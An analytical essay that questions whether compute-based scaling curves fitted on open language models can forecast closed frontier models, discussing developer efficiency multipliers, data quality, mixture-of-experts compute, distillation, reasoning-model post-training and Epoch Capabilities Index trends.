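Knowing a closed developer's average efficiency would help a forecaster less than one might hope, because models from the same company also differ widely. Among the ten major developers, after controlling for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

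A factor of 41 corresponds to a difference of 1.27 in the log-odds of the score. If the middle model scores 50 percent, the 10th and 90th percentiles are at about 35 and 65 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know the developer's efficiency must also allow for the spread between companies. If we take the ten coefficients at face value and assume normal distributions, this widens the range only to between 31 and 69 percent, so most of the uncertainty is about the particular model rather than the company.

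This probably overstates the problem for flagship models. Some of the residuals come from models that developers specialized for code or mathematics, or tuned in ways that hurt their general knowledge, and a company's main product is unlikely to be among the worst of these models. But MMLU-Pro is a broad test, and the gap was larger on a narrower one. When the team repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew to a factor of 186.

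### Does compute explain 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance?

The paper's best-known claim is that higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), from the research group behind the study, repeats the figure and describes that share of performance as "explained by scale alone". The calculation behind the figure does not measure how much of the difference between the leading models at a given time is due to compute, though a reader could easily take it that way.

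Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. For each, they added up the terms of the regression equation and calculated the compute term's share of the total. The share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

A share like this depends on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10^18 FLOP. With the same data and regression, a starting point of 10^22 FLOP gives 52 percent for Llama 2 70B and 81 percent for GPT-4.5.

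The difference between the two models doesn't have this problem, because the starting point cancels out. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the model residual −1.3, so compute alone more than accounts for the difference. But the paper uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, and an overestimate would inflate the compute term and produce a negative residual like this one.

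The paper's own figures rule out compute explaining 80 to 90 percent of the variance in performance between rivals' models. In the regression on the major developers' 61 larger models, compute, release period and developer together explain 61 percent of the variation, so compute alone can't explain more than that. Predictions based on compute can also be far off for a single pair of models. GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek V3 came out about two months apart, and by the paper's figures GPT-4.5 used 63 times as much compute. That should have put it 1.42 ahead in log-odds, but it was ahead by only 0.70.

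Mertens and colleagues checked whether their results depend on estimated compute by dropping the 16 models for which they had only estimates. This removes most of the closed frontier and makes DeepSeek V3, an open model, the top model of the last period, so the check can't confirm anything about closed developers. The compute figure for V3 is also a problem. From Llama 2 70B to V3, the log-odds rose by 1.84, and the paper attributes 1.5 of this, or about 81 percent, to compute. (The published breakdown contains an error, since its four parts add up to 1.2 but the stated total is 2.5.) If one counts only the parameters that V3 uses for each token, its compute is about four times that of Llama 2 70B, and at the same slope compute explains only a quarter of the rise.

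Compute still matters. Epoch AI reached a similar overall view by asking whether a company could make up for having a tenth of its competitors' compute. It guessed that new algorithms, copied ideas and training on rivals' outputs could narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not close it. The author stressed that the evidence was limited.

The MIT sample also leaves out *reasoning models*, which work through long chains of thought before answering, because the team had no data on how much compute that reasoning uses. When the team added the ten excluded models, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The frontier has since moved to reasoning models, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a case where a developer trained its newer flagship with less compute than the one before.

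### A flatter slope among larger models

The estimates so far assume one slope for all models. Mertens and colleagues also split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute and fitted each half separately. The slope was 1.096 (standard error 0.240) for models below the median and 0.467 (standard error 0.116) for those above it.

A hundredfold increase in compute raises a score of 50 percent to about 90 percent on the steeper slope and about 72 percent on the flatter one. A forecaster who fits a curve on small open models and extends it to the frontier would be using the steeper slope where the flatter one may apply.

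Treated as independent, the two estimates are about 2.4 standard errors apart, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though standard errors based on so few developers are unreliable. Diminishing returns to scale could be the cause. Several other things could be as well:

- Scores near chance exaggerate differences in log-odds. A rise from 1 to 3 percent after the adjustment for guessing, less than two points on the original test, adds 1.12 to the log-odds. That is more than the full sample gains from ten times the compute, and it affects mostly small models.
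- Errors in compute flatten a slope. The larger half contains the closed models with estimated compute, and DeepSeek V3 with a figure that seems 18 times too high.
- The halves contain different companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the smaller half.
- The log-odds scale assumes that a perfect score is attainable. If some questions have wrong answer keys, the best models run into a lower ceiling and the curve flattens early.

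The paper's robustness checks don't distinguish between these possibilities. Mertens and colleagues tried S-curves with flatter and steeper upper ends and got very similar results. They also let the slope vary by release period. It rose slightly, from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change was not statistically significant. Later models tend to be larger, so if scale itself flattened the slope, one would expect it to have fallen. But testing for change over time gives only indirect evidence on whether the slope changes with size.

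The split also undermines the multipliers, since each one is calculated by dividing by the slope. In the full sample, OpenAI was 2.2 times as efficient as Meta. Among the larger models, the gap between their coefficients is 0.70 and the slope is 0.467, which gives a factor of 31. Microsoft goes from almost six times as efficient as OpenAI to less than a third as efficient. A forecaster who wants to adjust a Llama curve for OpenAI's efficiency would have to choose between 2.2 and 31, and the data don't show which is right for the next model.

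### Whether one multiplier can hold at every scale

A constant multiplier means that a developer's advantage is the same factor for small and large models. There are reasons to doubt this even apart from the regression. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical improved algorithm whose advantage is a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. Measuring it only on small runs would lead to a severe underestimate of its advantage at large scale.

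*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from MIT FutureTech, attributes 91 percent of total efficiency gains to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale, when extrapolated to the compute frontier of 2025. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers that language models use today. The other was the rebalancing of model size and training text after Hoffmann's work on Chinchilla. Every major developer now has both, so these innovations can't explain why OpenAI and Meta differ. But if a closed developer has a private improvement whose benefits also grow with scale, smaller open models would reveal little about its value at the frontier.

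A dispute over another efficiency estimate raises the question of which developers belong in the sample at all. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given capability. It found that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages across capability levels. That is much faster than the shared progress in the MIT regression, partly because it follows the most efficient models and not the average one. (The MIT team's comparable figure is a 50-fold fall over its whole sample period among major developers, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.)

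A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were the main cause of the result. The commenter argued that both companies had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match theirs with relatively little compute. The commenter therefore wanted one estimate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the higher figure fell from about 60 to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

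They did agree that the analysis has another weakness, because it leaves out closed models without good compute estimates. The author noted that OpenAI's o1, if included, would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and that it plausibly used less compute. Without o1, the analysis treats Grok 3 as the first model at that level, so a less efficient developer represents the frontier.

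## Data quality, architecture and distillation

Closed developers may get more from their compute than open ones because they have better training text, a better architecture or a stronger model to distill from. A forecaster can correct for this advantage with one multiplier per developer only if that multiplier is the same at every scale.

### Constant factors and changes in slope

Suppose the scores of open models on some benchmark follow the line

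log-odds = 0.8 × (log₁₀ C − 25),

where C is training compute. The slope is close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated, and the line crosses 50 percent at 10^25 FLOP. Now take two invented closed developers. Developer A has cleaner data, which makes each of its FLOP worth 3.2 of an open developer's. Its line runs parallel to the open one, 0.4 higher. Developer B has an architecture that copes better with scale, so its line has a slope of 1.0. It meets A's line at 10^23 FLOP.

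| Training compute (FLOP) | Open models | Developer A | Developer B | A's multiplier | B's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 17% | 23% | 23% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10^25 | 50% | 60% | 69% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10^27 | 83% | 88% | 94% | 3.2 | 32 |

The two developers look identical at 10^23 FLOP. A forecaster who measured a multiplier of 3.2 at that scale and applied it at 10^25 FLOP would predict A's result correctly but underestimate B's by nine points.

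Most published estimates of efficiency can't distinguish a constant-factor gain from a change in the slope of the scaling law. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the statistical models tend to assume the slope stays the same, and the simpler methods have too little good data to detect a change. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets and teacher models among the likely causes of their developer effects, but their regression treats each effect as a constant factor.

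### Training data

The loss formula from Hoffmann's team, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gives one reason to expect better data to multiply effective compute by a constant factor. Suppose one token of cleaner text is worth q ordinary tokens, so that D becomes qD. Because compute is 6ND, a budget of C FLOP then allows the same combinations of model size and effective data as a budget of qC with ordinary text. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same in both cases, whatever C is. If q is 3, the compute multiplier is 3 at every scale.

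This works only if q stays constant as models grow. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) added a quality term to Hoffmann's formula and tested it by corrupting training text with different amounts of noise. Loss changed predictably with quality, and moderate corruption did little harm. But random noise only crudely represents the differences between two developers' training text.

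There is also evidence that q changes with scale when developers run short of fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that a "derived" token, such as one from a repeated document, is worth less fresh text as scale increases. A common rule of thumb allows about four passes over the same data. According to the paper's extrapolation, this rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on a conventional amount of text, and larger models should repeat data less. Rewriting text may work better than repeating it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments in which models often couldn't use a fact they had seen 100 times word for word, but could once the training text expressed it in varied ways.

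Several teams have measured the effect of data by keeping everything else fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used a standard recipe to train models on differently selected subsets of 240 trillion tokens of web text. For models with 7 billion parameters and 280 billion training tokens, changing only the details of the quality filter raised the MMLU score from 35 to 44 percent. On the earlier Llama 2 line, the same gain would take about 2.4 times the compute.

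Their final dataset did better still. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion of its tokens used a seventh of the compute of Llama 2 7B and scored five points higher. A Llama 2 model would need about eleven times as much compute to match it, again going by the Llama 2 line. This second comparison isn't controlled, since Meta's training recipe differed too.

The choice of training data still matters at somewhat larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Models trained on three different public web corpora averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 percent across ten tasks, a wider spread than the architectural change tested in the paper produced.

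Better corpora mostly stay better as models grow. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, and results at smaller scales had correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with results at 7 billion parameters. The three corpora in *FLUX* (2026) ranked in the same order at 530 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest test of this kind, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes. In about 80 percent of pairs, the corpus that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. *DataDecide* also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each corpus and extrapolating, but none was more accurate than this comparison for the same compute.

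If data quality were purely a constant factor, the curves would never cross, and only noise could reverse a ranking. Noise surely explains some of the 20 percent of rankings that were wrong, because repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model varied by up to two points on most tasks. A forecaster with a perfect ranking would still know only which corpus is ahead at the frontier, not by how much.

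*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of data with other improvements. It combined seven public training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public corpora from the same years, and measured performance as the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved it as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

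The authors doubt that data matters this much at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so they need carefully chosen data, while a large model can absorb text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat many times. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, but OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, and the authors expect the Pile to overtake it at larger scale. If it does, the curves cross, and a multiplier measured at 10^19 FLOP would favor the corpus that is worse at larger scale.

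Closed developers disclose little about the data they use. Li and colleagues point out that even Meta, Mistral and Google, which release the weights of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, don't release the training sets. Spending is the best available clue. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including reinforcement learning environments, and that the data company Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the leading labs use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test how well it works. Licensed text is even harder to assess because outsiders can't obtain it for experiments.

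Comparisons of public corpora suggest how large an advantage from better data could be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) interpret the results of Li's team as showing that most older web corpora are within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency. Li's team claims a factor of ten for its own corpus. A closed developer with much better data than everyone else could plausibly have an advantage in that range, but no public measurement confirms it.

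### Counting compute in mixture-of-experts models

Most open models in the older datasets are *dense*, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few, often one or two, for each token. For an MoE model, as with DeepSeek V3, the 6-FLOP rule should include only the *active* parameters, those used to process a given token.

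*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's first MoE language model, which had 16 billion parameters and matched Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, or about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If it trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, that compute corresponds to 2.8 billion active parameters. Counting all 16 billion would give 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a model 2.5 times as efficient as Llama 2 would look less than half as efficient. Outsiders therefore learn little about a closed model's compute from a rumor about its total size unless they also know the share of active parameters.

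When compute is counted correctly, MoE models are above the dense curve, but estimates of the gap differ a lot. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7 to 11 times the compute, while Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 2 from the literature. The 11 comes from dividing the GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B by those for DeepSeek V3, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models, including the chips. The 7 is more reliable because it comes from comparing an MoE model with a dense one that used the same compute per token.

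Sanderson and colleagues also think that the advantage of MoE grows with scale, because small models have too little capacity for experts to specialize. They base this on other researchers' results and did not include MoE in their own experiments. Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage as the same at every scale. Either way, a curve fitted on dense Llama models will underestimate a closed MoE model, and fitting one on open MoE models would be safer.

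### Architectural gains that grow with scale

MIT FutureTech's claim that two innovations produced most of the past decade's efficiency gains rests on experiments by Gundlach's team, which trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared the compute they needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, the fitted curves imply that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This is a very long extrapolation, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP.

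Open and closed developers all use transformers now, so a comparison between two transformers is more relevant to them. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four changes researchers had made since 2017 to the activation function, normalization, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule. The older version was less efficient, but its scaling curve had nearly the same slope. If closed developers are ahead because of private refinements of this kind, a single multiplier might be enough to correct for their lead.

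Other experiments make that less certain. In a case study on where to put the normalization layers, Lourie and colleagues found that the modern position works better as models grow, so at least one of the four changes may depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues tested several components in models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two ways of making attention more efficient hurt the smaller model, with compute multipliers of 0.67 and 0.52, but had multipliers close to 1 in the larger one. Three improvements that the paper classes as independent of compute were together equivalent to 3.5 times the compute in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger.

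Results from two model sizes are limited evidence, and these contain an inconsistency. In the larger model, both of the more efficient forms of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline. By the paper's own definition, their multipliers should therefore be at least 1, but the published figures are 0.93 and 0.96.

Closed developers have also seen gains disappear with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, saying many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer that can afford large test runs can discard these innovations and keep the ones whose benefits grow. Developers of small open models can't do this, so a curve fitted on their models could understate a closed developer's advantage at the frontier even if everyone knew the same ideas.

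Multiplying the effects of a closed developer's known improvements overstates its total multiplier. In Gundlach's experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. Patel and Han's figures show the same pattern. Their separate gains of 12 from data and 3.7 from recipes multiply to 44, but their yearly figure of 1.57 for both together compounds to about 15 over six years.

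### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns from worked answers that the teacher needed a lot of compute to produce. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute. Forecasters usually count only the compute used to train the student, so a distilled model appears far above the scaling curve. Synthetic data from a stronger model has the same effect.

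The gain from distillation disappears as the student approaches the teacher, so it isn't a constant factor. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation lets that developer reach its current capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't make another 10^25 FLOP model better than the first. Small models therefore benefit most, which makes the fitted curve too flat. In the example above, the open line rises from 17 percent at 10^23 FLOP to 50 percent at 10^25. If distillation has the same effect as ten times more compute for the small models and no effect for the large ones, the score at 10^23 rises to 31 percent and the fitted slope falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The flatter line then predicts 69 percent at 10^27 FLOP for a model trained without a teacher, instead of the correct 83 percent.

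When the teacher is a closed model, the forecast also becomes partly circular. A stronger closed model makes the next open students stronger at the same compute, which raises the open curve that forecasters use to predict closed models. Agreement between that curve and existing closed models is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the open models learned from the closed models being predicted. It is also weak evidence that the curve will predict the next closed model, which no open developer has been able to learn from yet.

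How much distillation has helped particular open developers is mostly conjecture. Epoch AI writes that how quickly DeepSeek approached the performance of OpenAI's o1 is easier to explain if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, but Epoch doesn't claim to know that it did. Epoch also cites Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation isn't the only reason Chinese models keep up with American ones. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running smaller, cheaper models at a given level of ability.

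Closed developers can also distill their own models. The Epoch author thinks there is some chance that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, was distilled partly from GPT-4.5. If so, even an exact figure for o3's own training compute would leave out the compute used for GPT-4.5.

Forecasters can drop distilled models from the sample, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does when it estimates efficiency. But they can drop only the models they know were distilled, and a developer that has trained on a competitor's outputs has little reason to announce it.

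### How quickly an open curve goes out of date

Data, architecture and distillation all keep improving, so a curve fitted on last year's open models will usually underestimate this year's closed ones. The table shows the size of the error under various estimates of yearly progress, for a model that the old curve puts at 50 percent. The last column assumes the slope of 0.8 from the example and the same factor at every scale.

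| Estimate | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data and recipes at small scale | 1.6× | 54% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3× | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 65% |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 69% |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, median | 16× | 72% |
| The same post, weighted average | 60× | 81% |

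The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between estimates. The 3× figure, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, has a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 64. The catch-up post's forecast for the coming year is about 20×, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating the 6× figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as k · ln(compute) + b, where b measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The paper estimates k as 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which implies yearly gains of about 5×, 4× and 20× respectively. Across all three confidence intervals, the yearly gain ranges from 1× to 50×, which would put the score in the table anywhere from 50 to 80 percent.

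The paper has no explanation for why the Llama 3.1 models have such a low k. Each estimate uses only four models, so the low value may be noise. If it is real, the slope of the curve changed between generations within a single company, and a forecaster has even less reason to assume that OpenAI's slope matches that of open developers.

The catch-up figures are probably too high to use in correcting a forecast about a frontier model. Developers who are catching up can copy published ideas and learn from stronger models, while a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. The catch-up figures are more useful for estimating how soon an open model will match today's closed ones.

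The lower estimates have a different problem. According to Epoch AI's author, who also worked on the 3× estimate, that estimate's statistical model assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the model attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimates yearly progress. If developers with little compute are the most efficient, it overestimates yearly progress.

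Comparing models from a single developer avoids this. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. From this difference, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year. On the example line, that would raise a prediction of 50 percent to between 56 and 64 percent. If gpt-oss-20b was distilled from larger OpenAI models, though, some of that gain comes from the compute used to train them.

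## Post-training, reasoning and inference compute

The efficiency estimates above measure what a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, which for most models means pre-training compute alone. This shortcut was reasonable while pre-training took up nearly all the computation, but it doesn't suit reasoning models, which arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Their developers add a long stage of *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. The models' long chains of thought also require *inference compute*, the computation a model uses while answering. The 6-FLOP estimate of pre-training leaves out both RL and inference, so two models that a forecaster plots at the same compute may have used very different amounts in total.

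### How much reinforcement learning adds

Few developers say how they divide compute between training stages. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU hours to turn its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1, or 5.5 percent of the 2.66 million it used to pre-train V3. (Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 implies a share closer to 20 percent, although rounding may account for some of the difference.) For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek put post-training at more than 10 percent of pre-training compute. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the scale of pre-training, which would roughly double total training compute.

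These are all small steps on a logarithmic axis. An extra 5.5 percent moves a model to the right by about a fortieth of an order of magnitude. Using the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, even a doubling would raise a score of 50 percent only to about 56 percent.

The gains from reasoning training are much larger than that. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The Llama 3.1 models were trained on roughly equal amounts of text, and going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters added 13.6 points, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The Llama 2 family gained about 15 points per tenfold increase. At those rates, gaining R1's extra 6.6 points through pre-training would take roughly three to seven times the compute, whereas DeepSeek used 5 to 20 percent more. These rates are rough because the index is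 imprecise for small models (the 90 percent interval for Llama 3.1 8B runs from 104 to 121), but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B provides a second comparison. In the same week of July 2025, Alibaba released one version that reasons at length and another that answers directly. The reasoning version scores 144.8 on the index and the other 139.0, a gap of nearly six points between models of the same size.

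Neither comparison isolates the training, because the reasoning versions also write far more before they answer. Part of the gain belongs to inference compute.

### A boundary that leaves post-training out of the equation

Zhang and colleagues get around the problem by not modeling post-training at all. They plot every model at the pre-training compute of its base model. A popular base such as Llama 3 8B then has a tall column of fine-tuned versions above it, all with the same compute and very different scores. The curve they fit runs near the top of these columns:

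q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is log₁₀ of pre-training compute and σ is the standard S-curve, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The curve's floor is y₀ and its ceiling is y₀ + L, which may be below 100 percent. Because β cannot be negative, the curve never falls as compute rises.

The best score in each column rises with the number of attempts, so using it would make a popular base model look more capable just because more people had fine-tuned it. The best score is also sensitive to outliers. A model on the leaderboard called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scores 83 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model built on the same base scores 36. Zhang's team didn't investigate the cause, but the name suggests the model was tuned to score well on benchmarks.

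The team therefore aims for the 98th percentile, using a *pinball loss*. A model that scores above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss for every point of distance, and a model below it adds only 0.02. The total is smallest when about 2 percent of the models lie above the curve, since 2 percent times 0.98 then balances 98 percent times 0.02. (The published version smooths the kink where the two penalties meet.)

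The S-curve did a little better on later models than the alternatives. Its average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 2.8 for a step function that takes a separate value in each range of compute.

### What the period tests show

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. The estimates at 10^24 FLOP below come from a fit to all four periods together.

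| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Result on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Some drift, mostly early |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | 54% | Moved upward |

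"Stable" means that the share of models under the boundary stayed within two points of 98 percent. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100 percent and so even a boundary that is much too high passes. The pinball loss, which also stayed steady on these four benchmarks, does penalize a boundary that is too high, but only at the 0.02 rate. This is tolerable for someone who wants a limit that new models won't exceed, because the test does catch a boundary that is too low, which is the more dangerous error for that use.

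The tests were also fairly easy in other ways. Each one looked only about three months ahead. They involved no extrapolation in compute, so they provide no evidence about larger training runs. Most of the "new" models were also new versions of old ones. By the team's counts for commonly used base models, about nine in ten models from early 2025 had a base model that was already common in the late-2024 sample. The boundary mostly had to predict what hobbyists and companies would do next with Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 14B, which is very different from predicting what a new developer will do with its own base model.

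The team also evaluated about 2,400 open models that weren't on the leaderboard, released from April 2024 to March 2026, though the paper's breakdown by base model adds up to only 1,346. The boundaries fitted on the leaderboard still lay above the best new scores on every benchmark except mathematics. This test is better evidence because it covers models released up to a year after the leaderboard's last ones and includes new families such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss. But more than three-quarters of the models in the breakdown come from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and none of the base models it names has more than 34 billion parameters.

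On mathematics, the boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of movement at lower compute. This complicates forecasting, because forecasters extrapolate to the frontier from the high-compute end.

A separate analysis, which relates the boundary to parameter count and release date, shows how far it moved. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of this reflects longer pre-training, since later models of a given size have usually been trained on more text. But a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP, and at that compute the boundary fitted to the leaderboard periods was only 54 percent on MATH Level 5. Even allowing for the difference between the two statistical models, a forecaster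 who relied on the leaderboard curve would have badly underestimated what people could do with such a model a year later.

The boundaries were less stable on an older version of the same leaderboard. Those for GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods, and by the third period extra compute brought little or no gain on any of the six benchmarks except MMLU. Zhang's team suspects that the tests were too old or that models had been trained on the questions. In either case, the stability in the table depends on which benchmarks are used and how long they have been in use.

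### The gap between base and post-trained models

In the same data, developers' official base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so fine-tuning adds little. They score far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training matters more. These are also the two benchmarks whose boundaries drifted, which makes sense if post-training was the main change over the period.

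This suggests that curves fitted on open models should predict closed models' scores more accurately on knowledge tests than on mathematics. If a company has a private improvement in post-training, its model could score far above the open-model boundary on mathematics while staying close to it on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models' scores often fall as compute rises, while the post-trained boundary rises much more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw accuracy. Some of that consistency probably comes from the method, because the boundary summarizes dozens or hundreds of models at each level of compute, whereas each base model's score reflects only that model.

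When the team compressed the six benchmarks into principal components, as Ruan and colleagues had done, only the first component's boundary rose clearly with compute. The boundaries for the second and third were almost flat, so even the best achievable result on those components seems to depend on something other than pre-training.

The paper explicitly warns that a new recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at the same compute. If that happened, too many models in the next period would exceed the old curve, and it would need refitting. A well-chosen subset of models gives nearly the same curve for about 20 percent of the evaluation budget, but refitting works only once enough models use the new recipe. For closed frontier models, that is after the release that the forecast was for.

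### The closed frontier after 2024

Reasoning models look like such a recipe. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the ECI scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that set a new high in their category when they came out. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises 6.

For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. The slower, non-reasoning line therefore covers March 2023 to February 2025, while the faster, reasoning line starts in September 2024. As a result, the difference between their slopes also reflects anything else that sped up after 2024, such as spending. The comparison is cleaner in the months when both kinds of model were being released. On the day GPT-4.5 came out, the reasoning line was at 143.8 and the non-reasoning line at 135.6, a gap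 of about eight points, or well over a year of progress at the non-reasoning line's rate.

The timing of the change is also less clear than the two lines suggest. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch describes this as roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on reinforcement learning. The five-month gap may not be meaningful, because it is hard to date a change in such noisy data, but it could also mean that the speed-up had other causes.

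Both analyses plot capability against release date. A steeper line could mean that companies were increasing their training compute faster, and that the relation between compute and capability had not changed. The best evidence against this comes from a single pair of models. In an article on their training compute, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less in total than GPT-4.5, even with reinforcement learning included. Its explanation is that extra post-training was bringing larger gains than extra pre-training, so OpenAI did more post-training on a smaller model.

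GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a rise of more than 12 points. A curve based on training compute would have predicted a slightly lower score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and allowing for five months of progress at the older rate would have added two or three points to that prediction. At the rate scores rise with compute in the Llama families, a gain as large as the actual one would take 6 to 35 times as much pre-training compute.

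This is one pair of models from one company, and OpenAI has disclosed neither model's compute. Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more compute than GPT-4.5. If developers scale up both stages together, compute may again look like a good predictor, at least for a while. The curve would then have different constants from the one forecasters fitted on models from 2023.

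So far, the new line has held up reasonably well. The last model in the fit is Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which scored 162.5. By mid-August no model had beaten it, while the line had risen to 164.5. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now top the index. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Epoch's September line predicts a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 165 to 174. Even a score of 174 would be within that interval, so it would not clearly show a new acceleration.

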